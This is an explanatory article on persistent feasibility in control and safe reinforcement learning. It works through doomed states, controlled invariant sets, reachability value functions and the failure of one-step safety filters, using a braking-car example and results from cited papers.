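# Persistent feasibility: states that are safe now but cannot avoid a later violation

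## How can a state be safe now and already doomed?

A controller that chooses its actions step by step under a safety constraint has persistent feasibility, or recursive feasibility, if the constrained problem it solves at each step still has a solution at every later step. Without this property, a system can satisfy its constraint so far and yet have no way to avoid violating it later. The usual example is a car approaching a wall. The car satisfies the constraint until it hits the wall, but once the gap is too small, the brakes can no longer prevent a crash.

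The problem arises in control engineering, robot motion planning and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Each field has its own terms for it, and Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) find in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the terms are inconsistent even among papers on safe reinforcement learning. Stating which actions each definition covers removes most of the confusion.

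### A constraint that must hold at every step

A state sₜ describes a system at step t in enough detail to predict what each possible action will do next. For the car, its distance from the obstacle and its speed are enough. An action aₜ is what the controller chooses at that step, such as how hard to brake. The dynamics f are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each state, aₜ = π(sₜ).

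A function h defines the safety constraint. A state s satisfies the constraint if h(s) ≤ 0 and violates it if h(s) > 0. The states that satisfy it make up the constraint set. The system must keep h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every step t = 0, 1, 2, and so on forever. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version, in which the constraint can also depend on the action and a random disturbance affects the dynamics. We can leave out the disturbance for now because doomed states exist even when the result of every action is certain.

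Take a car that updates its controls every 0.1 seconds and can brake at up to 10 m/s². At each step,

next distance = distance − 0.1 × speed

next speed = speed − 0.1 × braking

and the car stays put once its speed reaches zero. The constraint is that the distance must not fall below zero, so h(s) is simply minus the distance. Full braking takes 1 m/s off the speed at each step. From 10 m/s the car therefore covers 0.1 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 5.5 m before it stops. The table follows two cars that both brake fully from the start, one 5.5 m from the obstacle and the other 5.0 m.

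| Steps taken | Speed (m/s) | Distance, first car (m) | Distance, second car (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 (collision) |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0 | |

Even under full braking, the second car satisfies the constraint at the start and for seven more steps, then hits the obstacle at the eighth. Braking less at any step would leave the car at least as fast at every later step, so it would never be further from the obstacle than under full braking. The driver therefore cannot avoid a collision.

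(School physics gives a stopping distance of v²/20, which is exactly 5.0 m at 10 m/s, so a real car with these brakes would just touch the wall. The model car needs v(v + 1)/20 for whole-number speeds, because it travels through each tenth of a second at the speed it had at the beginning.)

The decisive mistake happened before the situation shown in the table. Suppose that one step earlier, the second car was 6.0 m away, moving at 10 m/s, and coasted. Had it braked at 5 m/s² or more during that step, it would have arrived at 5.0 m with a speed of 9.5 m/s or less, and full braking could then have stopped it in time. The constraint function has the same value in both cases because it depends only on distance, which is 5.0 m either way.

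### Every action fails, or this policy fails

A state s is doomed if it satisfies the constraint now, h(s) ≤ 0, but every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … leads to a violation, h(sₜ) > 0, at some later step t. A state is recoverable if at least one policy keeps h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step from s onwards. When outcomes are certain, every state in the constraint set is either doomed or recoverable.

Saying that every sequence of actions fails is a much stronger claim than saying that one policy fails, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a driver never brakes harder than 5 m/s² and so needs 10.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. At a distance of 8 m the driver will crash, but the state is still recoverable because full braking would stop the car with 2.5 m to spare. At 5.0 m, no policy can prevent the collision.

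*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses two sets to distinguish the two ideas. The feasible set of a policy contains the states from which that policy satisfies the constraint forever. The largest feasible set contains the states from which some policy does, so it includes the feasible set of every individual policy. Other papers use similar words only for what a particular policy can do. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines feasibility only relative to the current policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), "recoverable" and "irrecoverable" describe what happens when one particular backup policy takes over. In one of its examples, a cart balancing a pole, recoverable and irrecoverable trajectories both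 start inside the constraint set. The backup policy brings the recoverable one back to a region where it can keep the system safe, while the irrecoverable one leaves the constraint set, although a different controller might have kept it inside.

Testing one policy, or a handful, is still useful, because if any tested manoeuvre keeps the system safe for ever, the state is recoverable. If they all fail, the state may still be recoverable. *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States*, Bekris's survey of methods for robot planning, describes this as the standard approach, since an exact answer would require checking infinitely many plans of infinite duration. Planners instead check a small set of contingency manoeuvres and treat a state as unsafe when none of them works, so they will reject some states from which an untested swerve would have avoided a collision. Among static obstacles, braking as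 hard as possible is enough. For a moving obstacle with a known path, the robot can also try to match the obstacle's velocity.

The order of the quantifiers also matters when there are several obstacles. If a robot can avoid one obstacle only by swerving left and another only by swerving right, it could escape either one alone, but no single maneuver avoids both, so the state is doomed. Bekris describes a fast approximation that computes the doomed states for each obstacle separately and then merges the results. It misses exactly these cases, so it can classify a doomed state as safe.

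### The names

Bekris lists three motion-planning terms for collision-free states that inevitably lead to a collision: obstacle shadows, regions of inevitable collision, and inevitable collision states. He traces "regions of inevitable collision" to the work that introduced rapidly-exploring random trees, a planning method that grows a tree of possible trajectories.

In *The region of inevitable collision*, part of the online edition of his textbook *Planning Algorithms*, LaValle (2020) defines the region as the set of states from which the system will eventually enter an obstacle whatever actions it takes. His example is a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 m away. With the brakes of the model car, it would need about 40 m to stop. Plans in the book can end with a special termination action, but LaValle counts only plans that never use it, since otherwise a robot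 could "avoid" any collision by ending its plan just before impact.

Fraichard and Asama (2003), in *Inevitable collision states. A step towards safer robots?*, made the concept a subject of its own, formally defining it and the related notion of inevitable collision obstacles. In their definition, too, a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows. The obstacles may be fixed or moving, so the definition takes account of their dynamics as well as the robot's. The 2004 version, *Inevitable collision states*, applies the idea to a robot with limited sensing in a partly unknown environment. The robot must never enter a state where an unexpected obstacle would make a collision unavoidable. According to Bekris, Fraichard later set three criteria for motion safety: a robot must take account of its own dynamics, the future behaviour of the objects around it, and an infinite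 time horizon. Much of the rest of the subject deals with controllers that cannot compute over an infinite horizon.

Reinforcement learning researchers identified the same states while studying how an agent could explore the controls of a gas turbine without damaging it. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. The remaining states are safe. For the model car at 10 m/s, distances from 0 up to 5.5 m are supercritical. From 5.5 m up to 6.5 m the state is critical, because coasting for one step would doom the car. At 6.5 m or more, the car can coast for a step without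 harm.

In their simulated turbine, the current reward can be high even when a fatal transition is already unavoidable. Fuel runs from 0 to 1 and changes by at most 0.05 per step. More fuel brings more power and more reward, but each step multiplies the humming in the combustion chamber by twice the new fuel level, so the humming grows whenever fuel is above 0.5. Suppose the agent starts at fuel 0.5 and humming 0.1, and raises the fuel by 0.05 at every step. At fuel 0.85 the humming is still only about 1, and the agent can bring the turbine down safely by cutting the fuel at every step from then on. One further increase, to 0.90, earns a reward of about 3.1, compared with an average of 1.17 for the optimal policy and a fatal threshold of −1. But even if the agent then cuts the fuel at every step, the humming passes 10 at the fourth step and the transition is fatal. Every other sequence of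 actions ends in a fatal transition by the fifth step.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. They credit Hans and colleagues with similar definitions. They note that an engineer can usually specify which states are violations, such as a car touching a pedestrian. Specifying the irrecoverable states would require knowledge of the dynamics, so they do not ask the engineer to do that. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, call the same states unrecoverable, or dead ends.

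Papers on constrained reinforcement learning often use the word "infeasible" instead, but it has two meanings. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses it for states that are unsafe no matter which policy the agent follows. In control engineering, a state is infeasible if the controller's optimisation problem has no solution there, which depends on how the engineer formulated the problem. The model car 5.0 m from the obstacle is feasible in this second sense if the problem only requires the car to be clear of the obstacle at the next step. Yang and colleagues give the same example with one car following another. A state with far too high a speed passes the one-step test, and the problem becomes infeasible only later, when a collision at the next step is certain. They call passing this test initial feasibility. They also prove that the largest region in which feasibility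 can last for ever consists of exactly the recoverable states, those from which some policy satisfies the real constraint at every future step.

### Momentum, and the difference between doomed and trapped

A state outside the obstacles can already be doomed because a moving object cannot stop instantly. LaValle works through the simplest case, a particle of unit mass on a line, pushed by a force of at most 1 in either direction. From speed v, the particle needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so the region of inevitable collision extends that far from the obstacle on the side from which the particle approaches. The model car's stopping distance also grows almost with the square of its speed, from 5.5 m at 10 m/s to 21 m at 20 m/s and 46.5 m at 30 m/s.

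LaValle calls a system driftless if it stays where it is when the controller applies no action. For such a system, the region of inevitable collision is just the obstacles themselves, so checking that the present state is safe is enough to show that a future collision can be avoided. If the car's controller could set the speed directly and choose zero at any step, a gap of a millimetre would be as safe as a gap of a kilometre.

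The shape of the doomed region is harder to predict in two or more dimensions. A vehicle may be able to swerve round a small obstacle even when it is too close to stop. On the other hand, LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. The plane may be unable to avoid a crash once it is inside. Every state in the cave is then doomed, and so is every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid entering. The doomed region can therefore have a very different shape from the rock walls that cause it.

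LaValle gives the example of a car in a dead-end alley that cannot reverse and has too little room to turn round. If it keeps driving, it must eventually hit something. LaValle describes the car as trapped, but it lies outside the region of inevitable collision because it can avoid a collision by stopping. By the definitions above, its state is recoverable, since the policy "stop and stay there" satisfies the constraint for ever. The plane differs from the car only in that it cannot stop in mid-air.

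A system in a recoverable state can stay safe, but it may not be able to reach its goal. A controller can therefore end up in deadlock without violating any constraint.

### Why a limit on total cost does not exclude doomed states

Much of safe reinforcement learning uses a constrained Markov decision process instead of requiring h(s) ≤ 0 at every step. Each step carries a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises expected total reward while keeping expected total cost within a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the constraint as E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ, where c is the cost, ξ is the limit, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later costs count for less. The expectation E averages over the possible starting states and everything that may happen afterwards.

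Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the cost limit ξ is 0.05. One run in twenty puts the model car 5.0 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, and all other runs are harmless. The crash comes at the eighth step, so the expected cost is 0.05 × 0.99⁸, or about 0.046. This is below ξ, so the policy satisfies the limit even though it crashes one car in twenty. That is true whether those cars started in the doomed state or the policy drove them there by coasting from 6.0 m. If fast driving earns reward, the policy with the highest reward may well be one that uses up the allowed cost.

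Ma and colleagues object to averaging over starting states, because an average allows any particular state to be unsafe and doesn't show which ones are. In their braking task, where the strongest deceleration is 5 m/s², the boundary between states that can and cannot be saved follows directly from the stopping distance. A method trained on the average cost reproduced this boundary poorly. Yu and colleagues raise a related objection to averaging over time, because a vehicle must keep its distance at every moment and can collide in a single step even if its average distance is good.

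If costs count the steps spent in violation and are not discounted, the expected total cost is at least as large as the probability of any violation, so a cost limit of 0.05 keeps that probability at or below 5 per cent. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the different formulations. The car's doomed state has an immediate cost of zero, but its smallest expected future cost is 0.99⁸, or about 0.92. An agent that has learned this number could tell the state apart from a recoverable one, where the smallest future cost is zero. However, the limit applies to an average, which does not show the future cost from any individual state.

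Ma and colleagues impose the limit separately at each state, but the size of the limit still matters. Brahmanage and Kumar call a state persistently safe for a given budget if some policy keeps its expected future cost within that budget. With a budget of 0.95, the doomed car counts as persistently safe. This definition is sensible for costs such as fuel or wear, where a little is acceptable, but not when the cost represents hitting a pedestrian.

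A limit of zero allows violations only with probability zero. No policy can meet that limit if even a small share of the starting states are doomed. Learning also gets harder because, as Hao and colleagues note, feedback from violations becomes sparse as they become rare. The formulations that Wachi and colleagues survey use episodes of fixed length, so a car can enter a doomed state seven steps before an episode ends and still finish with a total cost of zero.

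## Which states can be kept safe for ever?

Control theorists look at sets of states because nobody can simulate infinitely many steps to show that a state is recoverable. If every state in a set has an action that leads back into the set, a system that starts there can stay there for ever. Checking this takes only one step of the dynamics from each state.

### Invariant sets

Suppose first that the policy π is fixed. A set is positively invariant under π if the system never leaves it once inside, meaning that f(s, π(s)) is in the set whenever s is. For a driver who always brakes at 5 m/s², the states in which the gap is at least the stopping distance form a positively invariant set. The gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount in each step, so a gap that was long enough stays long enough.

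When the controller can choose its action, a weaker condition is enough. A set is controlled invariant if each state s in it has at least one allowed action a for which f(s, a) is also in the set. This action may differ from state to state, and most other actions may lead out of the set. Stanford's lecture slides *Introduction to MPC, persistent feasibility* (2024) give both definitions.

For the model car, the states with zero speed and a non-negative distance form a controlled invariant set, because a stationary car can stay where it is. The constraint set is not controlled invariant, because at 0.5 m and 10 m/s every action takes the car past the obstacle. The set of states with a speed of at most 10 m/s and a distance of at least 5.5 m is not controlled invariant either, even though every state in it is recoverable. A car at 5.5 m and 10 m/s will be at 4.5 m one step later, outside the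 set. The car is still safe there, but the set leaves out states that it has to pass through while braking.

### Why there is a largest one

The union of any collection of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant. Any state s in the union belongs to at least one of the sets, say S. Some action takes the system from s to a state in S, which is also in the union. The union of all the controlled invariant sets inside the constraint set is therefore the largest such set, and it contains all the others.

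The largest controlled invariant subset of the constraint set is the recoverable set. Every state in a controlled invariant subset of the constraint set is recoverable, because the controller can always choose an action that keeps the state in the subset. Conversely, the recoverable states form a controlled invariant set. If some policy keeps the system safe from s onwards, the same policy keeps it safe from the state reached after the first action, so that state is recoverable too.

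The argument fails for intersections. A state can be in the recoverable set of each of two obstacles even though no single action leads to a state in both sets. Bekris's approximation, which treats each obstacle separately, can therefore miss some states that cannot avoid a later violation.

*Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) proved the result about the largest set in a more general form, where the chosen action must work for every disturbance in a given range. It also showed that if no fixed policy can hold the state in a region, no policy that changes over time can either. Earlier work, including *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971), had treated the problem over a finite time.

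Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced the same object for continuous time under the name "viability kernel". He presented it at a meeting in 1985, and the original motivation came from economics and biology, according to *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995). The system follows a differential inclusion, which gives a set of possible velocities at each state instead of a single one. The kernel is the largest closed subset of the constraint set in which the system can remain. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys what was by then a large literature on positively invariant sets and their uses across control theory.

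Once an engineer has the recoverable set, the controller can stay safe without further planning. At each step it may take any action whose next state is in the set, and there is always at least one. The car that coasted from 6.0 m at 10 m/s broke this rule because its next state was outside the set.

### Working backwards from the constraint

The definition doesn't say how to find the set. The standard method starts with every state that satisfies the constraint and repeatedly discards those that have no way to stay:

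K₀ = the constraint set

Kₖ₊₁ = the states s in Kₖ for which some action a gives f(s, a) in Kₖ

K₁ contains the states from which the system can satisfy the constraint now and at the next step. In general, Kₖ contains the states from which some choice of actions satisfies the constraint now and for the next k steps. If a round discards nothing, every remaining state has an action that keeps the system in the set. The set is then controlled invariant, and the procedure can stop. It is the largest such set, because no round can discard a state that belongs to a controlled invariant subset of the constraint set.

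For the car, each Kₖ sets a minimum distance for each speed. At 10 m/s the car travels 1.0 m in the first step whatever it does, so K₁ requires at least 1.0 m. To be in K₂, the car must have enough distance left after that step to be in K₁. Full braking slows it to 9 m/s, where K₁ requires 0.9 m, so K₂ requires 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 m. In general, the minimum distance at speed v in each round is 0.1 × v plus the previous round's minimum at speed v − 1.

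| k | Least distance at 5 m/s (m) | Least distance at 10 m/s (m) | Least distance at 20 m/s (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| Final value | 1.5 | 5.5 | 21.0 |

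The calculation removes the doomed state at 5.0 m and 10 m/s in the eighth round, the same step at which the car hits the obstacle. At 10 m/s the requirement stops growing at k = 10, when it covers the whole braking distance. At 20 m/s it stops growing after 20 rounds. If the car's top speed is 30 m/s, the calculation ends after 30 rounds. With no top speed it never ends, although the answer for any particular speed eventually stops changing.

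One number per speed is enough because a slower car, or one further away, is never worse off. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of ordering for a broader class of systems. It proves that if the dynamics preserve the ordering, any round that keeps a state also keeps every state ranked below it. An algorithm therefore needs to store only the boundary of each set.

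The boundary also depends on how the model treats time. At 10 m/s the recursion puts it at 5.5 m, while the continuous-time formula v²/20 puts it at 5.0 m. The difference is half the distance the car travels in one step, so with steps of 0.01 s the boundary would be at 5.05 m. An engineer who computed the set in continuous time and then used it for the model car would therefore count the doomed states between 5.0 and 5.5 m at this speed as safe.

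In continuous time there is no next step, so the test for invariance uses the direction of motion at the boundary. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states that a closed set is controlled invariant if and only if, at every boundary point, some action moves the state into the set or along its boundary. On the car's boundary, where the distance equals v²/20, full braking reduces the distance and v²/20 at the same rate, v. The state therefore moves along the boundary until the car stops at the wall. Any weaker braking takes the state out of the set.

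### When the recursion gives the right answer

On a finite set of states the recursion always ends, because every round except the last removes at least one state. With infinitely many states, a doomed state might survive every round. For example, a robot that cannot stop walking might stand at the entrance to infinitely many corridors. The first is one step long, the second two steps, and so on, and each ends in a pit, so the entrance is doomed. But for any k the robot can pick a corridor longer than k steps, so the entrance is in every Kₖ and no finite lookahead can show that it is doomed.

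Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions that rule this out. When outcomes are certain, they amount to three conditions. First, the constraint set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. Second, the set of allowed actions is compact, which means closed and bounded if each action is a list of real numbers, such as forces or angles. Third, the next state depends continuously on the present state and action. Under these conditions, the states that survive every round are exactly the recoverable states.

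For the proof, suppose s survives every round. Then for each k, at least one action leads from s into Kₖ, and the collection of such actions can only shrink as k grows. Each collection is closed because the sets are closed and the dynamics are continuous. Since the actions come from a compact set, these shrinking, non-empty, closed collections have an action in common. That action leads from s into every Kₖ, so the next state also survives every round. The surviving states therefore form a controlled invariant set. The robot at the corridors has no such action, because its choices are unbounded.

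Bertsekas gives a counterexample in which the actions are bounded but the dynamics are discontinuous. The state is a single number, and the edges of the surviving region, ±(1 + 2⁻ᵏ), approach −1 and 1 as k grows. Every number strictly between −1 and 1 survives every round. From any of these numbers, the controller can keep the state safe for any number of steps fixed in advance, but not for ever.

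Even when all the conditions hold, the recursion can continue forever. Suppose a number x doubles at each step, after which the controller can add or subtract up to 1, and the constraint is that x stays between −2 and 2. From x = 1.5, doubling and subtracting 1 gives exactly 2, so K₁ runs from −1.5 to 1.5. K₂ runs from −1.25 to 1.25, and Kₖ from −(1 + 2⁻ᵏ) to 1 + 2⁻ᵏ. The recoverable set runs from −1 to 1, which the recursion never reaches in a finite number of rounds. Even with the best control, a start at 1.1 violates the constraint at the fourth step, and a start at 1.001 at the tenth. The recursion eventually removes every state outside the recoverable set, but states closer to the boundary can take more rounds, with no upper limit.

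If an engineer stops this calculation early, the result still contains doomed states. A safer approach is to start with a small controlled invariant set and add the states from which some action leads into it. In the doubling example, we can start with the numbers from −0.5 to 0.5. The next sets reach 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1. Each of these sets is controlled invariant, so the engineer can stop at any point with a set that is safe to use, though it may be smaller than necessary.

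Fixing the policy can make the recursion easier to finish. If a linear feedback law brings a linear system back to a resting point well inside the constraints, late steps add no new restrictions because the state is already close to that point. *On maximal positive invariant set computation for rank-deficient linear systems* (2026) uses a recursion of this kind that ends after finitely many rounds. The resulting set is the largest for that feedback law, but it may leave out states that a different policy could keep safe.

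### A number instead of a set

Unlike the recursion, which determines only whether a state is recoverable, the safety value V(s) also gives the margin. It is the highest value h will reach from s if the controller keeps that maximum as low as possible. For the car, h is minus the distance to the obstacle, so V is the stopping distance minus the current distance. At 8 m and 10 m/s, V is −2.5 because the car can stop 2.5 m short of the obstacle. At 5.0 m and the same speed, V is 0.5, the distance in metres by which the car would overshoot if it could pass through the obstacle. A state is recoverable exactly when V(s) ≤ 0.

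The worst moment is either now or later, which gives the equation

V(s) = max{h(s), minₐ V(f(s, a))}

At 5.5 m and 10 m/s, h is −5.5. Full braking leads to 4.5 m and 9 m/s, where the stopping distance is also 4.5 m and the value is 0. The value at the starting state is the larger of −5.5 and 0, which is 0, as it should be on the boundary.

The safety value isn't the only solution. Suppose h never exceeds 10, and let W(s) = 10 for every state. The right-hand side becomes max{h(s), 10}, which is 10, so W satisfies the equation even though it classifies every state as one from which a violation is unavoidable. An algorithm that searches for any solution could return W.

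The correct solution is the smallest one, V, where V(s) is the lowest worst value of h that any policy can achieve from s. Given any solution W, a policy can always choose the action that minimises W at the next state. By the equation, W never increases along the resulting path and is never below h. W(s) is therefore at least as large as every value of h on the path, and so at least V(s). If W(s) ≤ 0, the same path stays within the constraint for ever, so s is recoverable. A wrong solution can therefore class a recoverable state as unrecoverable, but not the reverse.

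We can find the smallest solution by starting from V₀ = h and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, Vₖ(s) is the best achievable worst value over the next k steps, and the states with Vₖ(s) ≤ 0 are exactly Kₖ. Under the conditions of the previous section, the values rise towards V. Aubin and Frankowska also select the smallest solution in a different problem, minimising a discounted cost over infinite time. They characterise the value function as the smallest function with a certain monotonicity property, and their algorithm approaches the discrete version of the value function from below.

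A common way to guarantee a single solution is to make the right-hand side a contraction, an operation that brings any two functions closer together by a fixed factor each time. The undiscounted equation has two solutions, so its right-hand side isn't a contraction. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is why Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor in 2019. The discount factor matters mainly for learning the value from data.

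The continuous-time version of this approach is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, write the equation for a finite time horizon and then let the horizon grow. If the value settles down and nothing disturbs the system, it satisfies

0 = max{h(s) − V(s), minₐ ∇V(s) · f(s, a)}

where f now gives the velocity of the state and ∇V is the gradient, the direction in which V increases fastest. The second term is the rate at which V changes when the controller does its best. Either the present is the worst moment and V equals h, or the best action holds V constant. For a car braking in continuous time, V = v²/20 − distance. Driving forward raises it at rate v and full braking lowers it at rate v, so the two cancel.

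A large constant also solves this equation, because its gradient is zero. Choi and colleagues note that without discounting, the solution may be discontinuous as well as non-unique. Much of this literature instead computes the complement of the recoverable set, known as the backward reachable tube of the failure region. It consists of the doomed states and those that already violate the constraint.

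### What the calculation costs

Most systems have no formula for the safety value, and *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) describes the usual practice as solving the equation on a grid fixed in advance. With 100 points along each dimension, the car needs 10,000 values. A system with six state variables needs a trillion, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each, and each round updates all of them. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have used this approach on systems with at most six dimensions. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) cites this exponential growth in grid size with dimension as a reason to learn the value from samples.

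A grid introduces errors because the next state usually falls between grid points. Suppose the car's distance from the obstacle is rounded to the nearest whole metre. A car touching the obstacle at 4 m/s moves 0.4 m forward, and rounding puts it back at zero. The same happens at 3, 2 and 1 m/s, so the grid wrongly classifies the car as recoverable. Rounding down removes this error but makes every step of braking use up a full metre, so the least distance at 10 m/s becomes 10 m instead of 5.5 m. A finer grid reduces the problem but takes more computation. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1993) proved in *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case* that approximations on suitable finite sets converge to the viability kernel.

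Linear systems with linear constraints don't need a grid. If K₀ is a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, then every Kₖ is one too, and a computer can store it exactly, as a list of inequalities. To compute the next set, the algorithm lists the inequalities that the state and action must satisfy together, then eliminates the action. This elimination, called projection, can greatly increase the number of inequalities, so the computation required can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *Polyhedral control design*, by Houska, Müller and Villanueva, surveys methods for such sets.

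Ellipsoids take less computation than polytopes because a single matrix describes an ellipsoid, while a polytope can need many faces. Bertsekas showed how to use a recursive matrix equation to compute a controlled invariant ellipsoid for a linear system, along with a linear policy that keeps the state inside it. The method works only if linear feedback can stabilise the system and the controller's limits are wide enough relative to the disturbances. The ellipsoid generally covers only part of the recoverable set.

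### Building a set from one trajectory

Wafo Wembe and Saoud (2026), in *A Trajectory-Based Approach to Controlled Invariance and Recursively Feasible MPC*, avoid projection by searching for a single trajectory. The system must be linear, and the sets of permitted states and actions must be convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. The trajectory x₀, x₁, …, x_N must be finite, satisfy the constraints, and end inside the convex hull of its earlier states, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. That hull is then controlled invariant.

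Any state in the hull is a weighted average of x₀, …, x_(N−1), so the controller can average the actions used at those states with the same weights. Because the system is linear, the next state is the average of x₁, …, x_N with those weights. All of these states are in the hull, so the next state is too.

In the doubling example, the method needs only three states. From 0.5, the controller can subtract 1 after doubling to reach 0, and then add 0.25 to reach 0.25. This last state lies between the first two, so the interval from 0 to 0.5 is controlled invariant. The states that can reach this interval in one step run from −0.5 to 0.75, and those that can reach it in two run from −0.75 to 0.875. With more steps, the intervals approach the full recoverable set. Wafo Wembe and Saoud prove that this happens in general if the last state is strictly inside the hull and the constraint sets are bounded.

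The first test used a system with two state variables, only one of which the controller can influence. An earlier method returned an empty set. The trajectory method found a useful set in about one second with a trajectory of seven steps, and by working outwards it recovered the largest set after 2.7 seconds in total. A standard toolbox for polytopes also found the largest set.

The second test was a truck pulling one to four trailers, a system with three to nine state variables. Volumes in the table are comparable only within a row, because each row has a different number of dimensions.

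| Trailers | State variables | Toolbox: time, volume | Trajectory of 12 steps: time, volume | Trajectory of 12 to 24 steps: time, volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0.05 s, 21.7 | 1.8 s, 5.9 | not attempted |
| 2 | 5 | 0.66 s, 20.8 | 0.8 s, 0.13 | not attempted |
| 3 | 7 | no result after 52 s | 2.3 s, 0.0000032 | 20.6 s, 0.025 |
| 4 | 9 | no result after 401 s | 3.1 s, 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 151 s, 0.000065 |

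As trailers are added, the times in the 12-step column hardly grow, but the sets become very small. The trajectory method finds 27 per cent of the largest set with one trailer and less than 1 per cent with two. The full volume for three trailers is unknown, but a longer trajectory found a volume of 0.025, so the 12-step set covers at most about one part in 8,000 of the full set. For four trailers the share is at most about one part in 90 million. Working outwards recovered the full volume for one and two trailers, in 2.6 and 8.8 seconds, but gave no result for three or four. The earlier method from the first test took 9.6 and 307 seconds on the two larger trucks, but numerical problems in computing volumes prevented a comparison of the sets.

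The states and the weights in the average are both unknown, and the conditions multiply them together. This makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so a solver can fail to find a trajectory even when one exists. The user also has to find the length N by trial, usually by increasing it until the solver succeeds. The same condition can replace a precomputed terminal set in a planner. Wafo Wembe and Saoud tested this on a system of coupled tanks with four state variables and a horizon of 40 steps.

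## Why does a one-step safety filter run out of safe actions?

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it controls. The controller proposes an action, and the filter checks it against a safety condition. If the action passes, the filter leaves it alone. If not, the filter substitutes the closest allowed action that does pass. At every step it solves

minimise (a − proposed action)² over the allowed actions a for which test(s, a) ≤ 0

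Engineers rarely know the recoverable set, which would give them a perfect test, so they use a condition that is easy to check from the present state. If no allowed action satisfies that condition, the filter's problem has no solution and the filter returns no action, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out.

The simplest condition is that the next state must satisfy the constraint. For the model car, this means distance − 0.1 × speed must not be negative. Braking doesn't appear in the formula, so in any state either every action passes or none does, and the filter can never change an action.

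Suppose the controller coasts towards the wall at 10 m/s. The filter accepts this at 5.5 m, 4.5 m, 3.5 m, 2.5 m and even 1.5 m, because the car will still be short of the wall at the next step. After the 1.5 m step, the car is 0.5 m away and moving at 10 m/s, or 9 m/s if the controller braked fully during that step, and it will hit the wall whatever it does. This is the first point at which no action passes the filter, but the last chance to stop was at 5.5 m, five steps earlier.

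### Late effects, weak brakes and conflicting demands

Control engineers use the term relative degree for the delay before an action affects a constraint. In continuous time, it is the number of times one must differentiate the constraint function before the action appears. The derivative of distance depends on speed, and the derivative of speed depends on braking, so the car's constraint has relative degree two. If the controller could set the speed directly, the relative degree would be one.

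An obvious repair is to test the distance two steps ahead, which is

distance − 0.2 × speed + 0.01 × braking

The one-step test would be enough if the car had unlimited brakes. A car 1.0 m from the wall at 10 m/s could brake at 100 m/s² and stop within one step, just touching the wall. Any action that passes the test leaves the car able to stop in time at the next step, so the filter would never run out of safe actions.

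With the real braking limit of 10 m/s², full braking adds only 0.1 m to the distance two steps ahead. At 2.0 m and 10 m/s, the filter still allows the car to coast. One step later the car is at 1.0 m, and no action passes the filter.

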